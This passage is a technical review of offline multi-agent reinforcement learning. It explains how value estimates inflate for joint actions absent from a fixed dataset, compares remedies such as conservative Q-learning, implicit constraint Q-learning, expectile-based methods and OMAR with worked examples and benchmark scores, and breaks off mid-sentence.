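# Over-optimisation of learned objectives under distribution shift in offline multi-agent reinforcement learning

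## Learning from fixed records of several agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns which actions bring the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents share one environment, so the outcome of each agent's action depends on what the others do at the same moment. In offline MARL, the agents learn from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and act in the environment only after training. Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that trying out untested behaviour on a team of autonomous vehicles is dangerous and inefficient. Offline training avoids this by using logs of how people or older software did the same job, which often exist already.

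The problem arises because the agents maximise an estimate of future reward learned from the log, and this estimate tends to be highest for actions with little or no evidence in the log.

### States, joint actions and returns

In a simple example, five robots carry parcels through a warehouse. The *state* $s$ is everything that matters about the warehouse at one moment, such as where the robots stand and which parcels are waiting. At each step, all the robots choose at the same time whether to wait, move up the aisle or move down it. Each robot bases its choice on its own limited *observation*, such as a camera view of one aisle. The five choices together form the *joint action* $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^5)$, which has $3^5 = 243$ possible values. The warehouse then moves to a new state $s'$, and the whole team receives a single *team reward* $r$, such as 1 for each delivered parcel. The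 problem is cooperative because the robots share this reward. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines it formally.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that turns what an agent has observed into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Its quality is its expected *return*, the sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a parcel delivered 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one delivered now. A team that delivered one parcel every step forever would have a return of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

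The *Q-function* $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the return to expect if the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Nobody hands the agents this function. They learn an approximation to it, the *critic*, usually a neural network, by repeating the Bellman update:

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s',\mathbf{a}')$$

Suppose the robots delivered one parcel at some logged step, and the critic's highest value in the next state is 20. The right-hand side, the *target*, is then $1 + 0.99 \times 20 = 20.8$, and training moves the critic's value for the logged joint action towards 20.8. When actions are continuous, like the force on a robot's joint, it is impossible to check every action to find the maximum. A second network, the *actor*, instead learns to output actions with high critic values, and the target uses the actor's output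 as $\mathbf{a}'$.

Four of the quantities in the update come straight from the log: $s$, $\mathbf{a}$, $r$ and $s'$. The fifth, $\mathbf{a}'$, does not.

### Actions outside the record

The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the log, often an unknown mixture of people and programs. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the states and actions in the log and those that a new policy produces. Some shift is unavoidable, since a policy that never departs from the log cannot improve on it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) distinguish two forms in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A shift in states causes errors after training, when the agents reach states the log doesn't cover. A shift in actions causes errors during training, because the target uses the critic's value at $\mathbf{a}'$, which comes from the new policy rather than the log.

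A joint action can be missing from the data even when each agent's part in it is common. Suppose two of the robots share a narrow aisle. In half of the records the first drives in while the second waits, and in the other half they swap. Each robot drives in as often as it waits, but no record shows both driving in together. That combination is an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) joint action. The critic can estimate its value only by generalising from other inputs, and the resulting error is called *extrapolation error*.

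The shift in states causes mistakes even when the learner doesn't estimate values. Levine and colleagues consider a log that labels every state with the best action, and a policy that copies those labels with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on states like the logged ones. Over a task of $H$ steps, the best available guarantee on the number of mistakes grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. If the learner can also gather labels for the states its own policy reaches, the bound grows only as $H\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, those terms are 10 and 0.1. The bounds differ because, without those extra labels, one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state, where the error rate no longer holds and more mistakes can follow.

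### Why maximising picks out errors

Suppose that all joint actions in some state are worth exactly 0, and that the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one averages about 0.85 among 3 actions, 1.5 among 10, and 2.8 among 243. The action with the highest estimate is still worth 0, so its estimate consists entirely of error. The expected size of this error grows with the number of joint actions, and each additional agent multiplies that number.

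The Bellman update then passes the error on. If every update adds a constant bias $b$ to the target, the critic's error is $b$ after one round, $b + \gamma b$ after two, and in the limit

$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma},$$

which is $100b$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Put the 2.8 from above in the place of $b$, with fresh errors in each round, and the estimate settles near 280 in a world where everything is worth 0. This is a caricature. Actions that share a network also share mistakes, so 243 actions amount to fewer than 243 independent draws, and real biases vary from state to state. The accumulation itself is real enough, though. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) derive error bounds in which a matrix factor, $(I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$, multiplies the error of a single update. The factor adds up that error over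 all the steps the policy goes on to take, and for a constant error it reduces to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Online learning corrects overestimated values as the agents act on them. If the robots overrate "everyone moves up", they will soon try it, block one another and deliver nothing, and training on that experience lowers the value. Agents try overrated actions first, so they collect data where correction is most needed. Offline, the agents never try the action, so its value stays inflated. That value enters the targets for the states that lead up to it, and the error spreads through the critic.

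### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* here means raising a learned objective further while the true return stalls or falls. Levine and colleagues reproduce a clear single-agent case from 2019, in which researchers trained soft actor-critic, a standard actor-critic method, on a fixed dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. As training went on, the true return first improved and then fell sharply, while the targets became increasingly inaccurate. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which points to the actions in the targets as the cause, even though the curve resembles ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises a small dataset.

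Detecting over-optimisation requires tracking both the learned objective and the true return during training. Offline agents have only the learned objective. Researchers measure the true return by running the policies in a simulator, so someone with only a warehouse log could not use this check to decide when to stop training.

Training can also maximise a learned objective other than a critic. Some methods first fit a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward, and train the agents on experience the model generates. A policy can then score well under the model by steering into states where the predictions are too favourable. In other problems the log contains no reward, so the learner infers one from people's comparisons between pieces of behaviour. A policy may then score highly on the inferred reward but poorly by the standard those people had in mind. The remedy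 depends on the source of the error. Lowering the critic's values at unseen actions, for instance, does little about a learned reward that is already wrong on the recorded ones.

### Training together, acting apart

The warehouse team could run as one large agent that chooses among 243 joint actions, but a central computer would then have to receive all five camera feeds and send out orders at every step. Alternatively, each robot could learn alone and treat the other four as part of the environment. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) reports unsatisfactory results for both approaches. A robot that learns alone from the team reward is handicapped because most of the reward it sees comes from its teammates' actions.

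*Centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE) lies in between. During training, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the full state and every agent's observations. During execution, each agent acts only on its own observations. Amato remarks that nobody has defined CTDE formally. He also notes that papers on CTDE sometimes call the training phase "offline" to mean only that it comes before execution, with no fixed dataset involved.

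One family of CTDE methods, *value decomposition*, builds the team's Q-function from one function per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN), the method of the 2017 paper, add them up:

$$Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(o^i, a^i),$$

where $o^i$ stands for what agent $i$ has observed so far. Training compares only the sum with the target, so the single $Q_i$ are not forecasts of anything and may take whatever values make the sum fit. The gain is in the maximisation. The largest possible sum is the sum of the largest terms, so five robots need to look at 15 numbers in place of 243, and each can find its own part without the others.

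A sum is a tight restriction, however. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a game for two agents. Agent 1 first chooses between two rooms. In one room every joint action pays 7. In the other the payoffs are:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 1 | 8 |

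The best plan is for the agents to enter the second room and both play B, for a reward of 8. No sum of two functions, one for each agent, can reproduce the second room's reward table. The closest fit gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, and VDN learned values near those, with 6.51 for the best cell. Because 6.51 is less than the 7 available in the first room, the agents chose the first room and received 7 instead of 8.

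QMIX, the method Rashid and colleagues propose, replaces the sum with a *mixing network*, whose weights depend on the state, and imposes one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

QMIX requires that the team's value never go down when an agent's own value goes up, and enforces this with non-negative weights in its mixing network. This condition is enough to guarantee *individual-global-max*, the property that makes decentralised execution possible: when each agent picks the action with its own highest $Q_i$, the picks together form the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$. In the game above, QMIX learned the payoffs correctly and received 8. However, it cannot represent every team problem. If the 0 in the table were a 2, agent 1's better action would depend on what agent 2 does at that moment. No monotonic combination can express this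 exactly, although QMIX still finds the best cell in that small example.

A drawback of the individual-global-max rule for offline learning is that it doesn't require the joint action to appear in the log. In the narrow aisle, each robot may rate "drive in" highest on good evidence from its own records. The rule then selects "drive in" for every robot, which is the one combination that never occurred.

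Teams with continuous actions mostly use actors instead. *Plan Better Amid Conservatism* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the multi-agent method MADDPG, in which each agent's critic takes in the state and all agents' actions during training, while the agent's actor uses only local observations.

### Conservative Q-learning

The best-known single-agent remedy for inflated values is the *conservative Q-learning* (CQL) of Kumar and colleagues. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

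$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,Q(s,a)\Big) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average and $y$ is the Bellman target, $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\hat{Q}(s',a')$, computed with the previous critic $\hat{Q}$. The first term averages the critic's values over actions from a distribution $\mu$, normally the current policy or one that favours high-valued actions. Minimising the loss lowers these values and, because the second term is subtracted, raises the values of actions in the data. The last term is the ordinary value-learning loss, which moves the critic towards the target. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to this last term.

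If the critic can take any value at each state and action, the loss has its minimum at

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right),$$

with $\beta$ for the behaviour policy. Take two actions, and let the current policy choose the first with probability 0.9 where the data have it in 10% of cases. CQL lowers that action's value by $8\alpha$ and raises the value of the other, which the data favour, by about $0.9\alpha$. The adjustment therefore depends on how much more often the policy takes an action than the data do, whether or not the critic's value there was wrong.

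Kumar and colleagues prove that when $\mu$ equals the policy and $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's average value under the learned critic is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers only the average, so the critic can still overestimate the values of single actions, particularly those common in the data. With more data, a smaller $\alpha$ is enough for the guarantee to hold.

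The penalty accumulates over time steps through the same factor as the bias it is meant to offset, so an $\alpha$ that is somewhat too large can make the critic's value estimates far too low. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) lists several later methods that try to correct this over-pessimism and describes CQL's performance as highly sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$.

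### Test environments, dataset grades and scores

Most experiments in the field use three families of simulated tasks. The *multi-agent particle environments* are simple worlds with moving dots. In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding, and in predator-prey, three slow predators must surround a faster prey. *Multi-agent MuJoCo* splits control of a simulated robot's joints among several agents, so that a robot such as HalfCheetah runs only if they coordinate. The *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, which Rashid and colleagues introduced, uses small battles from StarCraft II. Each unit on one side is an agent with local observations, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy units. Map names give the line-up, so 3s_vs_5z means three Stalkers against five Zealots.

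The datasets come in grades, named after the skill of the policies behind them. Pan and colleagues built theirs for the particle environments as follows:

| Grade | Source of the data |
|---|---|
| Random | One million steps of a randomly initialised policy |
| Medium-replay | Everything the learner stored while training up to a medium level |
| Medium | One million steps of a partly trained policy |
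| Expert | One million steps of a fully trained policy |

Random and medium-replay data are poorer in quality but more varied in behaviour than medium and expert data. Shao and colleagues add a fifth grade, mixed, for StarCraft.

StarCraft results usually appear as the share of battles won. For the other two families, researchers convert the return $S$ of a trained team into a *normalised score*:

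$$100 \times \frac{S - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{expert}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

A random policy scores 0 and the expert policy scores 100. Scores can exceed 100, as when Pan and colleagues' method reached 114.9 on expert data from cooperative navigation.

All grades of data share the same scale, so whether a score is good depends on the data. In cooperative navigation, TD3+BC, a method that keeps the new policy close to the recorded actions, scored 108.3 from expert data and 29.3 from medium data, so a score of 48 from medium data would be a clear improvement. Win rates also depend on the data. On the StarCraft map 2s3z, Shao and colleagues trained teams by *behaviour cloning*, which imitates the recorded actions without a critic. The teams won 97% of their battles after training on expert data, 33% after medium-replay data and 16% after medium data. A high win rate from expert data is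 therefore weak evidence that a method estimates values well, since imitation alone can achieve one.

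## Five agents, 1,000 samples and exploding value estimates

Shao and colleagues built a very small problem on which ordinary QMIX still fails. Five agents start at random among three states. At each step, every agent stays, moves up or moves down, and the team does best when its agents reach state S2 and remain there. The problem is decomposable, so the limits of QMIX's mixing network do not explain the failure. The dataset has 1,000 samples, all with a reward above 80% of the maximum.

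When Shao and colleagues trained QMIX on these samples without adapting it to offline data, its value estimates grew exponentially, even though the discounted return has a maximum. The resulting policy performed poorly, although the samples contained only good moves and a team that copied them would have done well in the recorded states. Selecting only good moves probably made the critic's estimates worse, because without failures in the data every target is high, and nothing in training lowers the values of joint actions missing from the data.

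A constant bias in the targets, as in the earlier calculation, would level off at $b/(1-\gamma)$. An explosion requires a bias that grows along with the values. Suppose the highest value in the next state always exceeds the value of the recorded joint action there by a proportion $k$, because the network extrapolates upwards from what it has fitted. The update is then roughly

$$Q \leftarrow r + \gamma(1+k)\,Q,$$

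which diverges once $\gamma(1+k)$ exceeds 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a $k$ of just over 1% is enough. With $k$ at 5%, the estimates grow about 48-fold in 100 rounds and 2,300-fold in 200.

### How little 1,000 samples cover

Like the warehouse robots, these agents have 243 joint actions in every state. Ten agents would have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, so 1,000 samples could cover at most 1.7% of them in any one state.

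Real logs contain many repeated joint actions. Suppose all 1,000 samples come from one state, and each agent independently takes its usual action 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. Every agent then has about 50 examples of each of its two rarer actions, which looks like decent evidence. But the log will contain only about 53 of the 243 joint actions. All five agents take a rarer action in 32 of the 243, and the chance that any of these 32 appears in the log is about 1%. With ten such agents, the log contains about 208 of the 59,049 joint actions, or 0.35%, although it has about as many examples of each agent's individual actions as before.

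The number of states grows in the same way. If each of the five agents can be in any of the three states independently, the team has 243 joint states and 59,049 pairs of joint state and joint action.

Recent work on teams, such as *Partial Action Replacement* (2025) and *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (2026), starts from the same diagnosis. One response is to add an imitation term to the policy's training, as TD3+BC does, and this works well for single agents. *B3C* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) reports that overestimation is worse in teams, and that the imitation term easily ends up so strong that the policy can hardly improve on the data, or else fails to stop the critic from diverging. Its own remedy adds a direct limit on the critic's values.

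### Targets built from recorded actions

*In-sample learning* updates the critic only with actions that occur in the dataset. It grew out of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) introduced. BCQ trains an extra network to generate actions that resemble the recorded ones, then computes its target from the generated action with the highest estimated value. In a finite, deterministic problem, a policy that stays within the recorded transitions has no extrapolation error. But a learned generator still produces some actions that are not in the dataset.

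How much a few of them matter is the subject of a bound by Yang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Believe What You See*. They divide all pairs of state and action into seen and unseen, and ask how far errors that originate at the unseen pairs reach the seen ones. For a deterministic environment,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{seen}} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, p_{su}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\, p_{ss})}\;\varepsilon_{\text{unseen}},$$

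where $p_{su}$ is the largest probability that the policy goes from a seen pair to an unseen one in a single step, and $p_{ss}$ is the largest probability that it goes to another seen pair. Suppose every seen pair leads to an unseen one with probability 0.01. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the error at the seen pairs can then be about 50 times the error that arises at the unseen ones. This is a worst case, but it explains why a generator that is right 99% of the time may not be good enough. Only $p_{su} = 0$ removes the problem entirely, and more agents make it harder to get near zero with the same amount of data.

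Yang and colleagues tested this in a world with two states and two actions per agent, where the team earns a reward of 1 only if all agents choose the first action. Each dataset held 32 trajectories, with the same number of successful ones for every team size. BCQ's value estimates diverged with four agents, so the failure can occur with as few as 16 joint actions. Estimates from their own method, *implicit constraint Q-learning* (ICQ), stayed close to the true values with both two and four agents.

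ICQ starts from the fact that the ordinary target needs the critic's average value over the *new* policy's actions in the next state. One can compute that average from recorded actions instead, by weighting each of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',\mathbf{a}') = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}'\sim\beta}\left[\frac{\pi(\mathbf{a}'|s')}{\beta(\mathbf{a}'|s')}\,Q(s',\mathbf{a}')\right]$$

The weight is large for actions that the new policy takes more often than the behaviour policy $\beta$ did. Unfortunately $\beta$ is usually unknown, and hard to estimate when the log has several sources. Yang and colleagues get around this through their choice of new policy. They take the one with the highest critic value among all policies within a fixed distance of $\beta$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. That policy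 has a known form:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\beta(\mathbf{a}|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,\mathbf{a})}{\eta}\right)$$

Here $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\eta$ controls how strictly the policy follows the data. Dividing by $\beta$ leaves a weight that no longer contains it, and the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma\,\frac{1}{Z(s')}\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s',\mathbf{a}')}{\eta}\right)Q(s',\mathbf{a}'),$$

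where $\mathbf{a}'$ is the joint action that the log contains for the next step.

Suppose two joint actions appear equally often in the log for some state, with critic values of 10 and 12. At $\eta = 2$ they get weights of 0.54 and 1.46, which raises the average value from 11 to about 11.5. At $\eta = 0.5$ the weighted average is 11.96, and as $\eta$ goes to zero it approaches 12, the value of the better recorded action. If the critic also assigns 40 to a joint action that isn't in the log, none of these calculations use that value.

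The policy is trained to imitate the recorded actions using the same weights, so actions with high values count for more. A very large $\eta$ makes all weights equal and turns the method into behaviour cloning.

$Z(s)$ is an average over the actions recorded in state $s$, which is hard to estimate in a large problem because the log rarely contains the same state twice. *Oryx* (2025), a later method that builds on ICQ, describes the usual substitute, which is a sum over the mini-batch, the small random set of records used in one training step. This weights actions from different states against each other, so a routine move in a winning position can get more weight than a clever move in a losing one.

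### Dividing the weights among the agents

For a team, $Z$ would require a sum over all joint actions, and the policy above would need a central controller. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that the team's value is a weighted sum:

$$Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i(o^i,a^i) + b(s), \qquad w_i(s)\ge 0$$

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and $b(s)$ cancels against $Z$, so the weight of the joint action splits into one factor per agent, $\exp(w_i Q_i/\eta)/Z_i$. Each agent can therefore learn by weighted imitation of its own recorded actions. An agent whose $w_i$ is close to zero copies its recorded behaviour. The critic's target still uses the whole recorded joint action, but nothing ensures that the separate policies will combine into a recorded joint action when they run, even when every value is right.

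On StarCraft, Yang and colleagues collected 3,000 trajectories for each of ten maps, mixed evenly from three skill levels. ICQ outperformed behaviour cloning, which did reasonably well, as well as QMIX and multi-agent versions of BCQ and CQL, which all did poorly. They also tested altered versions of ICQ on the map MMM. Replacing its target with either of two standard alternatives, Q(λ) or tree backup, led to inaccurate value estimates and low returns. Removing the split across agents also gave low returns, even though the value estimates were then below the true value, so controlling overestimation is not enough for the team to perform well.

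### Expectiles and implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, approach the best recorded action by a different route. Their method, implicit Q-learning, is for single agents. It rests on a statistic called the *expectile*. The expectile of a set of values $x$ at level $\tau$ is the number $m$ that minimises the average of

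$$\left|\tau - \mathbb{1}(x < m)\right|\,(x-m)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{1}(x<m)$ is 1 if $x$ lies below $m$ and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$ this is the ordinary mean. At $\tau = 0.9$, a value above $m$ costs nine times as much as one equally far below it, so the minimum moves up towards the high values. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the maximum.

How quickly it gets there depends on how common the high values are. The following table gives the expectile for a state with two recorded actions, one worth 0 and the other worth 10:

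| Share of records with the better action | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.9$ | $\tau = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 1 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 |

Training alternates between two updates. The first fits a state value $V(s)$ to the upper expectile of $Q(s,a)$ over recorded actions. The second moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$ with the ordinary squared error, which averages over chance outcomes, so the estimates are optimistic only about the choice of action. A single update with the expectile loss on the whole target would be simpler, but it would overvalue an action that usually fails and once, by chance, led to an excellent state.

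Once the values have settled, the policy is trained by weighted imitation, with weights $\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\eta\big)$. These weights avoid ICQ's mini-batch problem because $V(s)$ is evaluated at the same state as $Q(s,a)$. Critic training doesn't use the policy, so a bad policy's actions cannot enter the targets.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that with exact values, $V(s)$ never exceeds the value of the best action in the data and approaches it as $\tau$ goes to 1. In-sample learning keeps unseen actions out of the target, but learned values are inexact, so a high $\tau$ can still favour recorded actions whose values are overestimated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this problem separately from missing data. It may explain why a high expectile level lowered implicit Q-learning's total return by 16.2% in single-agent tests in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement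 Learning Algorithms* (2023).

### Expectiles for a team: OMAC and OMIGA

Treating the team as one agent would mean taking the expectile over joint actions, most of which appear once or never. Wang and Zhan (2023), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Coupled Value Factorization*, take it separately for each agent. Their method, OMAC, splits both the state value and the Q-function:

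$$V_{tot} = \sum_i w_i^v V_i(o^i) + V_{share}, \qquad Q_{tot} = V_{tot} + \sum_i w_i^q\big(Q_i(o^i,a^i) - V_i(o^i)\big)$$

All weights are non-negative, and $V_{share}$ depends on the agents' observations but not on their actions. Each $V_i$ represents the highest $Q_i$ among the actions that agent $i$ takes in the data, which OMAC approximates with an upper expectile, so the terms in the second sum are zero or negative. If $V_{tot}$ is 20, one agent's action is 2 below its best with a weight of 1, and another's is 3 below its best with a weight of 0.5, the joint action is worth $20 - 2 - 1.5 = 16.5$. The joint action's value reaches 20 only when every agent picks its best action, so the individual-global-max property holds. The networks that compute the two sets of weights share a layer, which keeps credit assignment consistent between $V_{tot}$ and $Q_{tot}$. Wang and Zhan report better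 results on StarCraft than earlier offline methods, including ICQ.

The restriction to recorded actions is weaker here than in ICQ's target because it applies to each agent separately. In the narrow aisle, $V_{tot}$ can therefore still be the value of both robots driving in together, even though that joint action never appears in the data. The accuracy of that value depends on whether the team's true value splits in this way.

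*Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Global-to-Local Value Regularization* (2023) presents OMIGA, which starts with a penalty on how far the team's joint policy departs from the data. OMIGA converts this penalty into equivalent terms for the individual agents, so that each can learn from its recorded actions alone. OMAC, by contrast, applies its in-sample rule to each agent from the start.

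### What poor records cost

A method that learns only from recorded actions, such as ICQ, needs some of those actions to be good. Shao and colleagues say that ICQ's performance relies heavily on data quality, and their scores support this. The last column shows their own method, which lowers the critic's values for unseen actions one agent at a time and doesn't require the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour.

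| Task | Data | ICQ | Implicit Q-learning | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | Random | 6.3 | 5.5 | 62.2 |
| | Medium-replay | 13.6 | 10.8 | 52.2 |
| | Expert | 104.0 | 103.7 | 112.0 |
| Predator-prey | Random | 2.2 | 1.3 | 78.5 |
| | Medium-replay | 34.5 | 23.2 | 71.1 |
| | Expert | 113.0 | 109.3 | 118.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 7.4 | 7.4 | 39.7 |
| | Medium-replay | 35.6 | 58.8 | 59.5 |
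| | Expert | 110.6 | 115.6 | 118.5 |

These results come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and the ICQ scores come from earlier runs by Pan and colleagues. Still, the gaps on random data are too large for tuning alone to explain. A lack of information in the data can't explain them either, because a different method scored 62.2 and 78.5 using the same records.

Random data contain every kind of action, so in theory an in-sample method could find the good ones, but agents rarely choose them at the same time. If five agents choose at random among three actions, then when one makes the right move, all four teammates also do so only once in 81 times. In most records, its good action is combined with other agents' mistakes and receives little reward. As the expectile table shows, a good outcome that makes up 1% of the records hardly changes the estimate at $\tau = 0.9$.

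Yang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about data quality. When they trained on good, medium and poor data from the map MMM, ICQ's results changed little, while those of behaviour cloning dropped drastically. They argue that the weights let the policy perform better than the average of the logged data. The formula for ICQ's policy supports this for actions that appear in the data. An action that makes up 1% of the records becomes as likely as the other 99% together once its value is higher by $4.6\eta$, but an action with no records keeps a probability of zero whatever its value.

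Shao and colleagues' StarCraft results partly support the reply. Their mixed datasets are half medium and half expert, so they contain good data to select. After training on mixed data, behaviour cloning won 21% of its battles on 5m_vs_6m, while ICQ won 67% and implicit Q-learning won 76%. On 2s3z, ICQ won 85% and cloning won 44%, but implicit Q-learning won only 19%. Neither ICQ nor implicit Q-learning beat cloning on 3s_vs_5z. The medium data come from a single policy, so there was much less to select. All three methods won between 16% and 18% of their battles on 2s3z after training on them.

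Kostrikov and colleagues make a stronger claim for single agents, that in-sample learning can exceed the best behaviour in the log by joining good parts of different records. In Yang and colleagues' single-agent tests, ICQ scored 51.0 on a large maze that requires such joining, while behaviour cloning scored 0. Joining works because one record's good ending can follow another's good beginning, with every step still in the data. Good actions by different agents are harder to join. If only the first robot acts well in one record, and only the second acts well at the same moment in another, neither record contains the joint action in which both act well.

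## Penalising unseen actions one agent at a time

Unlike in-sample learning, conservative value learning estimates values for joint actions absent from the data and uses a penalty to keep those values low. The penalty can compare new and recorded behaviour for each agent separately or for the whole joint action. Separate comparisons miss dangerous combinations of actions, but a penalty on the joint action grows so fast with the number of agents that it leaves a large team little room to improve. Counterfactual Conservative Q-Learning (CFCQL), by Shao and colleagues, changes one agent's action at a time and keeps the teammates' actions as recorded.

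### A separate critic for each agent

The simplest approach gives every agent its own critic $Q_i(o^i, a^i)$ and applies CQL to it as though the agent were alone. Pan and colleagues use the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_i + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(o^i,a^i)\sim D}\big[M_i(o^i) - Q_i(o^i,a^i)\big], \qquad M_i(o^i) = \ln\sum_{u} e^{Q_i(o^i,u)},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the agent's ordinary value-learning loss and $u$ runs over all its possible actions. $M_i$ is a smooth stand-in for the maximum. For three actions with values 5, 10 and 12 it comes to 12.13, so minimising it mainly lowers the highest value.

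This penalty takes little compute and is still in use. *XAI-Guided Conservative Decentralized Execution for Offline Multi-Agent Network Slicing* (2026), for example, applies it separately to agents that divide up a communications network's capacity. But it does not penalise a bad combination of actions that are each familiar. In the narrow aisle, each robot often drives in, so the penalty does little to discourage either from doing so, even when both drive in together.

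Pan and colleagues found a second weakness when they trained per-agent CQL on medium-replay data from Spread, a task in which $n$ agents must cover $n$ landmarks without colliding. CQL's improvement over the behaviour policy shrank dramatically as the team grew from one agent to five. The improvement did not shrink in a control version where each agent had its own landmark and a reward that depended only on its distance from that landmark, which suggests that the difficulty comes from coordination.

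Pan and colleagues trace the problem to the actor. When they plotted one agent's critic values over its possible actions, the actor's choice was near a low local peak. Gradient ascent kept it there, although actions further away had higher values. In a task that needs every agent, one agent stuck in this way can spoil the result for all. Training the actor more did not help. Raising the number of actor updates per step from one to five changed the return from 268 to 279, and 20 updates gave 264, all within the spread between runs.

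Their remedy, *offline multi-agent reinforcement learning with actor rectification* (OMAR), adds a search that doesn't rely on slopes. For each observation it draws ten candidate actions from a normal distribution, shifts the distribution towards those with high critic values, and does this three times. The candidate with the highest value, $\hat{a}^i$, then becomes a second goal for the actor, which maximises

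$$(1-\omega)\,Q_i\big(o^i,\pi^i(o^i)\big) \;-\; \omega\,\big(\pi^i(o^i)-\hat{a}^i\big)^2.$$

The weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly this term pulls the actor towards $\hat{a}^i$, the action found by the search. Replacing $\hat{a}^i$ with the recorded action would give the imitation term of TD3+BC.

OMAR therefore maximises the learned objective harder. This risks the over-optimisation seen in the earlier examples, but it helps here because the conservative critic has already lowered the values of many unseen actions, and the actor was missing good actions to which the critic gave high values. In cooperative navigation, OMAR raised the score of per-agent CQL from 24.0 to 34.4 on the random data and from 20.0 to 37.9 on the medium-replay data. On four StarCraft maps, its average gain in win rate over CQL was 76.7%. Single agents can also get stuck, and in a large maze with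 one agent, OMAR scored 157.7 and CQL 94.6. In cooperative navigation, however, the gain was much larger for teams than for one agent.

A central critic, which takes all agents' actions as input, can at least represent the difference between one robot in the aisle and two, but it is harder to learn from a fixed dataset. Pan and colleagues compared two versions of TD3, an actor-critic method, without any offline correction. On expert data from cooperative navigation, the version with separate critics scored 75.5 and the version with central critics scored 1.6. They attribute the gap to the central critics' larger number of inputs, which makes the value function difficult to learn without exploration. A central critic therefore needs more protection from extrapolation error than separate critics do.

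### A penalty on the whole joint action

Treating the team as one large agent and applying CQL to the joint action gives the method that Shao and colleagues call MACQL. It minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;\mathbf{a}\sim\boldsymbol{\mu}}\,Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;\mathbf{a}\sim\boldsymbol{\beta}}\,Q(s,\mathbf{a})\Big) + \mathcal{E}(Q),$$

where $\mathcal{E}(Q)$ is the ordinary value-learning loss. The difference from single-agent CQL is that *every* agent may choose something new in the first term.

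The strength of this penalty depends on how far the new policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ departs from the data. Write

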